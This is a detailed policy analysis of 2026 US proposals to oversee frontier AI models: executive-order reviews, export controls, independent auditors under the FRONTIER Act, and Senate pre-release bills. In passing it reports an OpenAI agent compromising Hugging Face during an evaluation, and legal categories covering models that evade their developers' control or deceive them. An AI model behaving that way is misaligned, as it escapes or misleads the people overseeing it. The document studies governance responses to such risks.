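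The disclaimer in the White House's order could not have prevented that. It says that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. It does not stop an agency from using its existing powers under other laws, and the order expressly leaves those powers intact. Another clause says that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so Anthropic could not have sued on the basis of the disclaimer alone. Conner called the export controls a "stark contradiction" of the order. They certainly contradicted the impression the order gave, but they probably did not conflict with its wording.

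It is unclear whether the Commerce Department had the power it used. Export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A Harvard Law Review blog essay argued that applying this theory to AI model access is a stretch. The department could in principle have added the models to its list of controlled items, but the category that would have covered them came from a Biden rule that Trump officials had rescinded in May 2025.

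A writer at Just Security, a law and policy site, had argued in June that courts would quickly stop any permit system that lacked a basis in statute. But courts could do so only if someone sued. When OpenAI received a request, it had a launch waiting and good commercial reasons to comply rather than spend months in court proving it could refuse.

On June 26, the day of OpenAI's limited release, *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, concluded that the order had in practice created an involuntary licensing system. Conner argued this more fully in August, saying that no single step amounted to licensing but that the government was now deciding what standards models had to meet, who could use them early and when the public could have them. After the action against Anthropic, any developer that received a request would know what might happen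 if it refused.

The argument about incentives is strong, but the two cases differ. Anthropic had already released Fable when the government intervened, which resembles a power to block more than a licensing requirement. OpenAI held back most of its launch until the administration agreed, which is much closer to a licensing requirement. Two models in one month also don't show that every developer needs permission. The claim would be weaker if a company had since released a covered model without review and faced no consequences, and stronger if other companies had waited as OpenAI did.

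NetChoice's side of the argument faces a further difficulty. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without an agreed process, the government would still obtain access to models, through private channels and on terms set case by case. The events in June looked very much like what they had described. They thought the remedy was a clearer procedure, perhaps written by Congress. Cancelling the order would not have removed the Commerce Department's export powers, and might have left developers with even less idea of what officials wanted.

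Conner also considered the demands of Biden's order on AI companies small compared with those of the new system. That comparison is awkward for NetChoice, which had celebrated the order's repeal. Biden's reporting duty left developers free to choose their release dates, a freedom OpenAI did not have in practice in June 2026, even though cooperation under Trump's order was nominally voluntary.

Customers could make review hard to refuse even without pressure from officials. In TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*, Lisa Falzone of Athena Security suggested that buyers might come to see federal review as a sign that a model is trustworthy. The article compares this with FedRAMP and SOC 2, two security schemes that began as voluntary and became important in technology purchasing. Cooper and colleagues added that a developer that declined review could face criticism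 if its model later caused harm.

Pressure from customers is less worrying than a threat from the government, because a developer can try to persuade customers with other evidence, such as an independent audit. Customer pressure may still favour large companies. Trevor Horwitz of the security firm TrustNet told TechTarget that established developers could handle a review more easily than smaller competitors, which was also one of the 2023 arguments against licensing.

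### The unpublished framework

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, around the 60-day deadline, but did not publish it. Several senators wrote to ask for details. In *The Many Open Questions*, published on the legal site Lawfare on October 13, Conner (2026) raised questions that remained unanswered, including which models the framework covered, who had access to it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

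Officials have a reasonable case for keeping the hacking tests secret, since a developer could train its model to do badly on tests it had seen, and criminals could learn which weaknesses to look for. Neither reason applies to the deadlines, how officials choose partners or how a developer can object. Without published rules, an outsider cannot tell whether officials treated two companies with similar models the same way. Conner imagined a president approving a favoured company's model while holding back its rival's.

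The framework's secrecy also conflicts with BSA's position. BSA had praised a transparent process and hoped for similar partnerships abroad, but other governments will struggle to copy a framework they cannot read. If the rules do restrict sharing models with foreign governments, a British or Japanese testing body might be unable to examine the same model before its release.

Conner accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate. He wanted Congress to give the president an explicit, temporary power to restrict a model, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. That would be more openly coercive than the June order, but it would give a developer in OpenAI's position a decision it could challenge.

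The administration formally answers the charge of licensing with the disclaimer in the order, and Trump has continued to describe its approach publicly as voluntary. When he and company leaders signed the September accord on internal controls and outside audits, he told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". According to Rugaber and colleagues, he also planned to name someone to oversee the accord and suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the same meeting that how to address the technology's risks was "still under discussion".

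In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a comment for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) judged the accord a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions open. The accord does little to address Conner's concern, because the companies' promised steps would not limit what the Commerce Department could do to their models.

BSA sent the Senate Commerce Committee its conditions for frontier rules on July 10, two days after OpenAI received approval. Unlike the NSA's classified benchmark, the compute threshold BSA asked for would let a developer work out before training whether a rule might apply to its model. The letter does not show that the restrictions changed BSA's mind.

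## The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act: compulsory outside audits

On June 4, two days after President Trump signed the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It proposed mandatory outside checks on developers, which the order had left out. The two representatives wanted comments before introducing a formal bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft was nearly 300 pages long, and much of it concerned education, jobs and research.

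On July 23 they and four colleagues introduced a shorter bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

Both texts would make the biggest developers hire an independent verification organization (IVO), an outside body with a federal licence to assess them. The developers would not need a licence.

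### What changed in seven weeks

| | Draft of June 4 | Bill of July 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest developer covered | Over $50 million in revenue last year | Any company that has trained a frontier model |
| Who must hire an IVO | Developers with over $500 million in revenue last year | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months |
| How often the IVO reports | Twice a year | At least every six months |
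| Separate compliance audit | No, the IVO does both jobs | Yes, every year, by an auditor that needs no licence |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Emergency power to suspend a model | None | Held by the Commerce Secretary |
| Who runs the system | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Expiry | After three years | None |

Fewer companies would need an IVO under the bill, but the sponsors made most of the other rules stricter. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* attributes the changes to seven weeks of feedback, which also led the sponsors to narrow the preemption of state law.

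The bill's funding provisions are weaker than the draft's. The draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, ten times what Congress gave it for fiscal 2026. CAISI could also have paid technical experts more than normal federal salaries, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. But J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen warned in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) that without federal workers to enforce it, the draft was "just words on paper". The bill names no sum, and the only fees it mentions pay for registering developers. Branch's criticism applies even more to the bill, because the new Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks and IVOs and would have to review every incident report developers filed.

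### Which models and dangers count

Both texts define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A model that used 0.8 × 10^26 operations in its first training run and 0.3 × 10^26 in fine-tuning would be covered because the total is 1.1 × 10^26.

Under this way of counting, a company that adds a little training to someone else's model might count as having trained a frontier model if the original was already above the 10^26 threshold. The draft's $50 million revenue test would have protected most small firms from this. The bill dropped that test, so a clearer definition matters more.

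The Under Secretary could raise the threshold but not lower it. If better methods let a developer build an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, Congress would have to lower the threshold.

The bill's duties concern catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

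- given help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The draft did not list cyber weapons or require the harm to come from a single incident. Suppose a model acting on its own steals $10 million from each of 200 companies over several months. The $2 billion total could have met the draft's definition, but each theft is far below the bill's threshold. The bill also excludes harm from information publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, and harm by a model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially.

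### Three firms under the bill

Suppose three firms have each trained a model above the threshold. Hazel is a start-up, Larch is the developer from earlier examples, and Rowan is a large technology company. The bill counts the revenue and AI spending of each firm and its affiliates over the previous 36 months.

| | Hazel | Larch | Rowan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $30 million | $900 million | $24 billion |
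| AI spending | $600 million | $4 billion | $30 billion |
| Category | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
| Publish a report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obey emergency orders | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes | Yes |
| Register with the Commerce Department | No | Yes | Yes |
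| Summarise risks from its own use of its models, normally every three months | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hire an auditor every year to check compliance with the framework | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hire an IVO to assess whether its precautions are adequate | No | No | Yes |

Suppose Hazel earned $20 million last year, Larch $600 million and Rowan $12 billion. Under the draft, Hazel would have had no duties, while Larch and Rowan would each have needed an IVO twice a year. The bill removes that requirement for Larch and gives Hazel a few duties.

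Larch's yearly auditor has an easier question to answer than Rowan's IVO does. Suppose Larch's framework allows release if testers can get working malware from the model in no more than 5% of attempts, and they succeed in 2%. The auditor would confirm that Larch followed its own rule, while an IVO would also judge whether 5% was low enough. Policy Gradients, a newsletter, makes the same distinction in its analysis of the bill and notes that the compliance auditor need only show basic competence. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements for frameworks could stop Larch from choosing an absurdly high limit, but the bill lets the Under Secretary decide how strict those requirements are.

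A company must pass both financial tests to enter a higher category, so a laboratory that had spent $20 billion of its investors' money and earned $40 million would be in the same category as Hazel, with no framework and no auditor. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Scott Franklin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, praised the bill for tying coverage to investment in research and development. The revenue test can defeat that purpose. It protects start-ups with expensive ideas and no customers, but a model's danger does not depend on whether its developer has started selling it.

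The fines would also burden smaller developers more. A developer that breaks the rules on reports, frameworks or audits could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation. Thirty days of one violation could cost up to $30 million, equal to three years of Hazel's revenue and about 0.1% of Rowan's.

### What must happen before a release

Neither the draft nor the bill would require developers to complete an audit or an IVO assessment, or to get government approval, before releasing a model.

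A developer must publish its report on a new model before or at release, so Larch could put the report and the model online together. The report covers the model's intended uses, any restrictions, and the results of risk assessments under the developer's safety framework. Hazel doesn't need a framework, so its report might contain no safety test results.

The bill also bars a large developer from building or releasing a frontier model unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. A large developer that fails to file owes $10,000 a day. The statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the bill does not let the Under Secretary reject it on the ground that the model is dangerous, so the requirement only slightly resembles licensing.

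The developer's own framework could still delay a release. If Larch promises in its framework to test for biological weapons before every launch, skipping those tests would break federal law. But Larch could drop the promise on November 25, release the model on December 1 and publish its justification for the change on December 25, as long as the revised framework still met the Under Secretary's minimum requirements.

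In 2023, critics of licensing warned of long waits for approval. Under the FRONTIER Act, a slow IVO would not delay a launch, but it would leave the government and the public badly informed.

### How an IVO would assess Rowan

To get a licence, an IVO would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff. The Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate. Licensing would partly address TechNet's complaint that AI auditors lacked established credentials, but enough IVOs would still have to be set up. Under the bill, Congress's own auditors would report every year on how many IVOs exist and whether they can meet demand.

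Suppose Rowan's IVO finishes a report on March 1 that finds the safeguards against biological weapons too weak. The IVO must send the report to Rowan and the Under Secretary at the same time, so Rowan cannot press for a softer version before the Under Secretary sees it. Rowan has until March 15 to say what it will do, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether the response is enough. By March 31 Rowan must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes this judgment, and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

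Rowan could disagree with the IVO and keep selling the model. The bill describes the IVO's corrective actions as recommendations, and it sets fines for failing to hire an IVO, give it access or reply to it, but none for rejecting its advice. The Under Secretary's rules might still make some corrections compulsory, because the bill calls for provisions on when corrective action is mandatory but gives little detail on what they should contain.

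The standard that the IVO applies is also unusual. A developer's precautions are acceptable if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Rowan expects its model to bring $60 billion in benefits, and the IVO sees a 2% chance of a disaster costing $500 billion. The expected loss is:

0.02 × $500 billion = $10 billion.

On that calculation the model passes easily, despite a one-in-fifty chance of disaster. The bill requires the IVO to make this kind of comparison, though it need not put everything in dollars. An expert in biological weapons may be a poor judge of economic benefits and might have to rely on Rowan's own figures, which Rowan has an incentive to inflate.

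Rowan would choose and pay its IVO, so it might look for a lenient one. For the yearly compliance audit, the bill itself bans financial ties between auditor and developer and forbids payment that depends on the result. For IVOs, it leaves the equivalent details to regulation. An IVO still has a reason to be careful, because the Under Secretary must revoke its licence if the models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. The draft contained no defence for an IVO whose warnings the developer had ignored, but the bill protects an IVO that identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. That protection might encourage IVOs to report every conceivable weakness.

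Audits under the bill would start slowly. If Congress enacted it on January 1, 2027, the rules would be due on June 30. If the first IVO with capacity then got its licence on September 1, Rowan could wait until September 2028 to hire an IVO, and the first report might arrive in March 2029. The draft would have required developers to hire an IVO within a year of enactment, whether or not any were ready, but it would have lasted only three years, enough for about four rounds of audits.

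### Incidents and emergency orders

The bill's 72-hour period starts when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. Such incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. If anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

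The sponsors had a recent example from July, when an OpenAI agent compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI took responsibility on July 21 and said it had deliberately left safeguards off for the test, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Erin Houchin, another Republican sponsor, said such incidents should not stay "behind closed doors". The Hugging Face incident would probably have counted as a loss of control under the bill, though the bill does not define that term.

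The draft would also have counted any failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures. Read literally, that could have required a report whenever a user tricked a chatbot past its filters. The bill dropped this category and added one for a model deceiving its own developer, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

The biggest addition to the bill was an emergency power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An IVO that found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, but could skip this step if the danger was too urgent. The developer could ask for a hearing within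 10 days of receiving the order, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. The provisional order would end after 45 days unless a final order replaced it. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed.

Hazel could not challenge the provisional order by itself in court, except to argue that the law was unconstitutional. The government could therefore keep a model off the market for 45 days before a judge considered whether it was dangerous. That is longer than the 30-day review in Trump's June order and the 12 days OpenAI waited that summer. But the Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, and would have to send Congress a copy of every order within three days. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

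In return, the bill would make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop attempts to do so by other means. This might have helped Anthropic and OpenAI in June, although officials could have cited a different reason, such as espionage. The bill would also have partly addressed NetChoice's fear of vague powers over technology companies, although the power it creates is strong.

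### What the associations said

NetChoice welcomed the draft more warmly than the other groups did, but was the only one to criticise its audits directly. Its policy director, Patrick Hedger, applauded the sponsors and called the draft "a great start". He liked the national standard, the planned study of government censorship, and the decision to penalise people who misuse AI rather than impose "unfair liability" on developers. He wanted to change the "aggressive auditing regime" and the data-sharing requirements, which he thought could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records at risk.

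The draft's audits applied only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so "entrepreneurs" is a loose description of the companies concerned. Hedger did not say that NetChoice would oppose the draft if the audits stayed in.

BSA's statement was more careful. Its head of US government relations, Craig Albright, called the draft a "credible and substantive" effort (BSA, 2026). He approved of a stronger CAISI, support for workers and research, international coordination, and restored legal protection for companies that share information about cyber threats. He said only that BSA looked forward to giving its views on definitions, thresholds, auditing and reporting. Those four topics cover almost everything the draft would have compelled frontier developers to do, so BSA praised the draft without accepting its central requirement.

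TechNet's president, Linda Moore, said the draft "should help advance the long-overdue conversation" about national rules. She wrote that Americans rightly wanted safeguards, transparency and accountability, but she did not mention audits. In 2023, TechNet had considered compulsory audits premature. It may have changed its mind since then, or chosen to argue about the details in private.

Marty Durbin testified for the US Chamber on June 30 before the House subcommittee on commerce, manufacturing and trade, but he mentioned neither the draft nor its audits. Both of the draft's sponsors sit on that subcommittee (IAPP, *A view from DC*). Durbin (2026), in *Marty Durbin Written Testimony*, asked Congress for a national framework based on risk and intended use. He named five other bills and laws and urged the committee to pass one of them, a national privacy bill, quickly. The hearing also covered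 robotics, quantum computing and European regulation, so the omission is weak evidence of the Chamber's view.

Some of Durbin's principles fit the draft badly. He wanted lawmakers to rely on existing laws first and to write narrow new rules when novel harms arise that those laws don't cover. His example was a recent law against sexual deepfakes, which Congress passed after many people had suffered from them. Acting after the harm is a reasonable way to deal with deepfakes, but a poor way to deal with an event that could kill more than 50 people at once. He also said that voluntary standards can often address risks better than rigid mandates, and told Congress to reject "prescriptive" rules that freeze technology in place.

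An IVO system would provide some of what the Chamber asked for. Durbin wanted rules that focus on outcomes and adapt as technology changes. The bill sets an outcome, adequate protection against catastrophe, and lets each IVO propose its own methods and update them. In Trahan's collection of endorsements, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praised the IVOs for making the system adaptive "in a way static rules never could". The Chamber could still object to the cost, as it did in 2023, or to the examiners' access.

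We found no statement by ITI or CCIA on either text. Flynn, testifying for ITI a week after the draft came out, told senators that frontier models had caused a major shift in cybersecurity. His request for a permanent CAISI matched one part of the draft. The closest statement from CCIA came in March, when CCIA (2026) supported the Future of AI Innovation Act because the bill would promote guidelines and standards through NIST and partnerships between government and companies. We can't tell from these positions whether ITI or CCIA would accept compulsory audits.

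TechNet is the only one of the six for which we found a statement on the July bill. It called the earlier draft "a constructive starting point", warmer than anything it had said about the draft in June. On the bill itself, Moore welcomed only "the continued evolution of the conversation" and promised to keep working with the sponsors "as well as other lawmakers". She also left out her earlier complaint about a patchwork of state laws. The sponsors had narrowed preemption by then, which may have reduced TechNet's interest, but she did not say so.

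Trahan's office published a list of endorsements within a week of the bill's introduction, and none of the six associations was on it. Most of the endorsements came from researchers and groups that want stronger safeguards. Charlie Bullock, who had defended Biden's reporting rule, called the bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Such praise might make a trade association more cautious about endorsing the bill, though a week is also a short time to consult dozens of members.

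### Would audits expose trade secrets?

NetChoice did not say which secrets it meant, but an auditor might see many, including a developer's training methods, the weaknesses of its safeguards and the abilities of its unreleased models.

Publication poses the smallest risk to developers, because the bill lets them redact trade secrets, cybersecurity details and the workings of their safeguards before publishing a report, as long as they explain what kind of information they removed and why. If officials think Rowan has redacted too much of an IVO's report, they can ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions. The bill requires Rowan to publish a redacted copy of each regular report, which goes further than the draft that NetChoice criticised. Under that draft, IVO reports would have gone to CAISI, which would have published only aggregate summaries of the findings.

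The auditors would see everything they reasonably needed, without redactions. For the yearly compliance audit, Larch could make them work on its premises and restrict their note-taking and copying. Rowan could impose security rules on its IVO, but the rules would have to be reasonable and narrowly designed to protect secrets. If Rowan used the rules to withhold important test results, the IVO would have to say so in its report.

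These rules address much of NetChoice's objection, but they don't cover what assessors remember. Nothing in the bill forbids an assessor who had spent six months studying Rowan's safeguards from taking a job at a rival, though the Under Secretary could address this in the rules on conflicts of interest. Rowan could still sue an IVO that leaked its secrets, because the bill's immunity for IVOs covers losses from catastrophic risks, not breaches of confidence.

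The bill exempts IVO reports from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), but it has no matching exemption for incident reports or for the unredacted versions of other documents that developers must send to the Under Secretary. FOIA's general protection for trade secrets would probably cover much of this material. The draft was stricter, since it barred CAISI from publishing information from companies without their consent. It also barred governments from using that information to regulate the company that provided it, which was hard to reconcile with the draft's fines.

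State attorneys general could also sign up to receive reports, so dozens of offices might hold information about the same model. The bill gives them redacted copies of an IVO's regular reports. It does not specify redaction for the supplementary reports that an IVO must file within seven days of finding that an earlier conclusion no longer holds, and those could describe exactly how to get past a model's safeguards. NetChoice's objection is a good one on this point, and the sponsors could meet it by extending the redaction rules to those reports without weakening the audits.

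## Bills that would let the government stop a release

The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act covers only imminent catastrophes. Three Senate proposals would also give the government a say over ordinary releases.

Mitt Romney, a Republican, and four colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in the Senate on December 19, 2024. That Congress ended two weeks later, and AGORA lists the bill as defunct. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had proposed the 2023 licensing framework, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the Senate on September 29, 2025. The third proposal is a draft that senators were negotiating in September 2026. Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that they had not published a text. The last column of the table therefore relies on press reports.

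| | Romney bill | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | 2026 Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Safety | Nobody rules on the model, but the Energy Department runs the tests | Under negotiation |
| On what evidence | A government-designed test that the developer runs | Whether the developer takes part and supplies what the department requests | Unsettled, but Commerce could demand proof of precautions and send auditors |
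| How fast | Within 90 days of accepting the developer's notice | No deadline | Not reported |
| Appeal | To the Commerce Secretary, who has 90 days | None in the bill | To a federal court |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million a day, and up to 10 years in prison for knowingly releasing a banned model | At least $1 million a day | Not reported |

### The Romney bill's 90-day review

The sponsors wanted to address only extreme national security risks, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office. Their bill covers models that are available to people in the United States, were trained with more than 10^26 operations, and are either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology or hacking. A developer would test its model for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, submit the results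 and notify the Under Secretary that it planned a release. The Under Secretary could then start a review, and could ban the release if the developer had not reduced those risks enough.

Suppose Larch, the imaginary developer, files on December 1 and the Under Secretary accepts its notice that day. The review must end by February 28, and Larch must hear the result within five days. If the answer is no, Larch can ask for a second review, which may take another 90 days, and then appeal to the Commerce Secretary. If Larch uses every stage, the process could last until early September, nine months after it filed. The appeal is hardly independent, because the Commerce Secretary is the Under Secretary's boss. The bill doesn't provide for an appeal to a court, though federal law generally lets companies challenge an agency's final decision.

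The bill bans the release of a model that the Under Secretary has prohibited, but it does not expressly require developers to wait during a review. The Commerce Secretary could set timelines by regulation and would probably need to, because without a waiting period Larch could file its results and publish the model's weights on the same day. A ban in February would then be useless, since thousands of people might already have copies.

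The test measures how much a model adds to what people could do without any frontier model. In Larch's earlier experiment, the model raised the number of volunteers who completed a laboratory task from 10 in 100 to 30. The bill would count all 20 additional successes, even if 28 in 100 volunteers could already complete the task with a rival's model on sale and Larch's added only two more. This prevents developers from excusing a new model by pointing to one already on sale. However, banning Larch's model would do little for safety if the rival's stayed on sale.

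The Under Secretary would start from results the developer had produced, so half-hearted testing would make a developer look safer. The bill reduces this problem by having the government design the test and letting the Under Secretary demand further materials. It would also authorise $50 million for the new office, five times what Congress gave CAISI for fiscal 2026, but does not specify how long the money should last.

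### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's condition for release

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would make cooperation with federal testing a condition of release. Anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to join an Energy Department testing programme and hand over whatever the programme required, which could include the model's weights, code and training data. The department would test the model for dangers under classified conditions and give the developer a report. But the bill sets no standard that a model must meet, and it doesn't let the department ban a model for performing badly in the tests.

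The bill also does not require the department to finish testing before a release. As the bill is worded, Larch could supply everything on November 30 and launch the next day, unless the department decided that taking part meant waiting for the results. The bill does not define taking part, so a dispute over this would be likely.

The department can delay a release mainly through its requests for information. Suppose it asks for Larch's training data on November 20, and Larch refuses because some of the data belongs to a hospital. Larch could argue in court that the programme did not need the data, but if it released the model in the meantime and lost, it would owe at least $1 million for every day of the violation. Most companies would postpone the launch or hand over the data. A developer could lose weeks even if no official had found its model dangerous, and the bill gives it no quick way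 to settle the dispute.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) concluded that the bill gave the Energy Department no formal regulatory power but amounted to a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to become active regulation. That outcome is not certain, because Congress would have to pass another law. But the bill does point towards regulation, since it would require the Energy Secretary to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress within 360 days, including licensing requirements. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, "including potential nationalization", and would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

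The bill's definitions are much broader than Romney's. The department would collect data on how likely certain incidents are, including serious damage to "healthy labor markets" and any case in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions. Read literally, the bill would count a chatbot as out of control if it wrote 300 words when asked for 200. That would not block the chatbot's release, but it could add irrelevant cases to the evidence Congress is supposed to use for permanent rules. The bill provides no new funding, so the department would have to pay for the tests out of its existing budget.

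The two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, after AI agents broke into public websites. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", they wrote in a letter reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act before its pre-election recess.

### The Senate draft of September 2026

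By then Senate Majority Leader John Thune was working on a different bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that the bill would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks.

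Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, adds that the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable precautions, and could send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who should run the tests. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to run them.

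The court's exact role could matter more to a developer than who tests the model. A developer that has to sue after officials block its model loses sales until a judge decides. If officials must instead persuade a judge before blocking a model, as Anthropic's draft bill would require, the public bears the risk while the court decides. A short emergency order followed by a quick hearing would limit both problems. The FRONTIER Act allows such an order but restricts court challenges to it.

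*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on September 29 that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz said the committee could not take up a bill until after the election. According to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), Cruz wanted a role for "independent judges" in AI safety.

Cantwell, who was not part of the negotiations over Thune's bill, published her own principles on October 7. Earlier in the year she had co-sponsored a bill for voluntary testing standards, which is close to what most of the six associations preferred. She now wanted binding NIST standards, "continuous" testing by the government and outside groups, and independent audits. She left enforcement for later, so it is unclear whether officials could stop a release. Roll Call noted before the midterm elections that she could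 chair the committee again if Democrats took control of the Senate.

Any such bill would need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Trump said in September that existing law gave the government adequate tools. His administration had used one of them, export controls, against Anthropic's models in June, without a published standard or a deadline. Under any of the three Senate proposals, a developer would at least know more than Anthropic did then.

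### From New York to the Senate

Two letters show some associations' views on rules that apply before release. Neither responds to the three Senate proposals, so the letters are evidence of a general view but do not establish any association's position on a particular bill.

On May 12, 2025, BSA, CCIA and NetChoice joined the Chamber of Progress, R Street and other groups in a letter to New York's legislative leaders opposing a state bill on dangerous uses of AI, later enacted as the RAISE Act. Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Target NY AI Measure to Curb Public Safety Risks* (2025) reports their complaint that the bill would unfairly require developers to address potential harm in advance. One of their main concerns was that it would impose a "prophylactic, pre-deployment regulatory regime". The Romney bill would also have been preventive, but an association could object to prevention by New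 York and still accept it from a single federal office.

In a July 10, 2026 letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, BSA accepted that preventive rules might be appropriate for a few models, but only those that can give "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, or with advanced cyberattacks. BSA said developers might also have to report certain incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, but to one national body and with enough time to report after discovering an incident.

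BSA's most important concession was the capabilities test. Such a test requires someone to examine what a model can do before deciding whether the rules apply to it, and if the rules are meant to prevent harm, the examination has to come before release. BSA did not say who should conduct the examination. It still opposed routine reports to regulators and wanted to protect trade secrets, and it did not mention a power to block releases.

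BSA may also have moved less than the difference between the letters suggests, because it signed the first with groups whose views it did not entirely share and wrote the second alone. It might have accepted a narrow federal rule in 2025 if Congress had asked. The July letter does not show that CCIA or NetChoice changed their minds. In January 2026, CCIA was still telling New York senators that new laws should address only demonstrable harms that existing law had missed.

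Of the three Senate proposals, Romney's comes closest to BSA's conditions. It has a compute threshold and covers almost the same threats. But Romney would use a capability test to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, whereas BSA would use one to decide whether the law applies. Larch would therefore have to file results under Romney's bill even if its model proved harmless. Its laboratory result would also be harder to classify, because tripling a beginner's chance of success is a clear increase in risk but may fall short of expert-level help. The bill would require developers to submit results before every release, which looks much like the routine reporting that BSA rejects.

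The Hawley–Blumenthal bill matches BSA's position much less closely. It has no capability test to narrow its scope, and it would let officials demand the material that developers most want to keep secret. The 2026 Senate draft focuses on the most advanced models and would override state laws, both of which BSA favors, but BSA wrote its letter two months before reporters described the draft.

### Punishing harm or preventing it

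There is a good case for acting only after someone does harm. Most models will never contribute to a disaster, and officials may be poor at guessing which ones will. A preventive rule burdens every developer it covers, while a court acting afterwards knows what went wrong and can make the responsible company pay. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat took this approach in October 2026 with a draft bill that would make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers.

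The argument depends on the punishment being an effective deterrent, though, and NetChoice preferred penalizing people who misuse AI to imposing what it called "unfair liability" on developers. The prospect of prosecution will not deter a terrorist who expects to die in an attack. If developers also face little liability, the law gives them little reason to make the attack harder.

Even full liability would not be enough for the worst cases, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose Larch is worth $20 billion and its model has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected harm to the public is:

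0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion.

Larch's own expected loss is only:

0.01 × $20 billion = $0.2 billion.

A $1 billion safeguard that removed the danger would be well worth the cost to the public, but not to Larch. Economists call a company in this position judgment-proof. Congress could require developers to buy insurance, but an insurer that could face a $500 billion claim would want to examine the model first, so Larch would still face a check before release.

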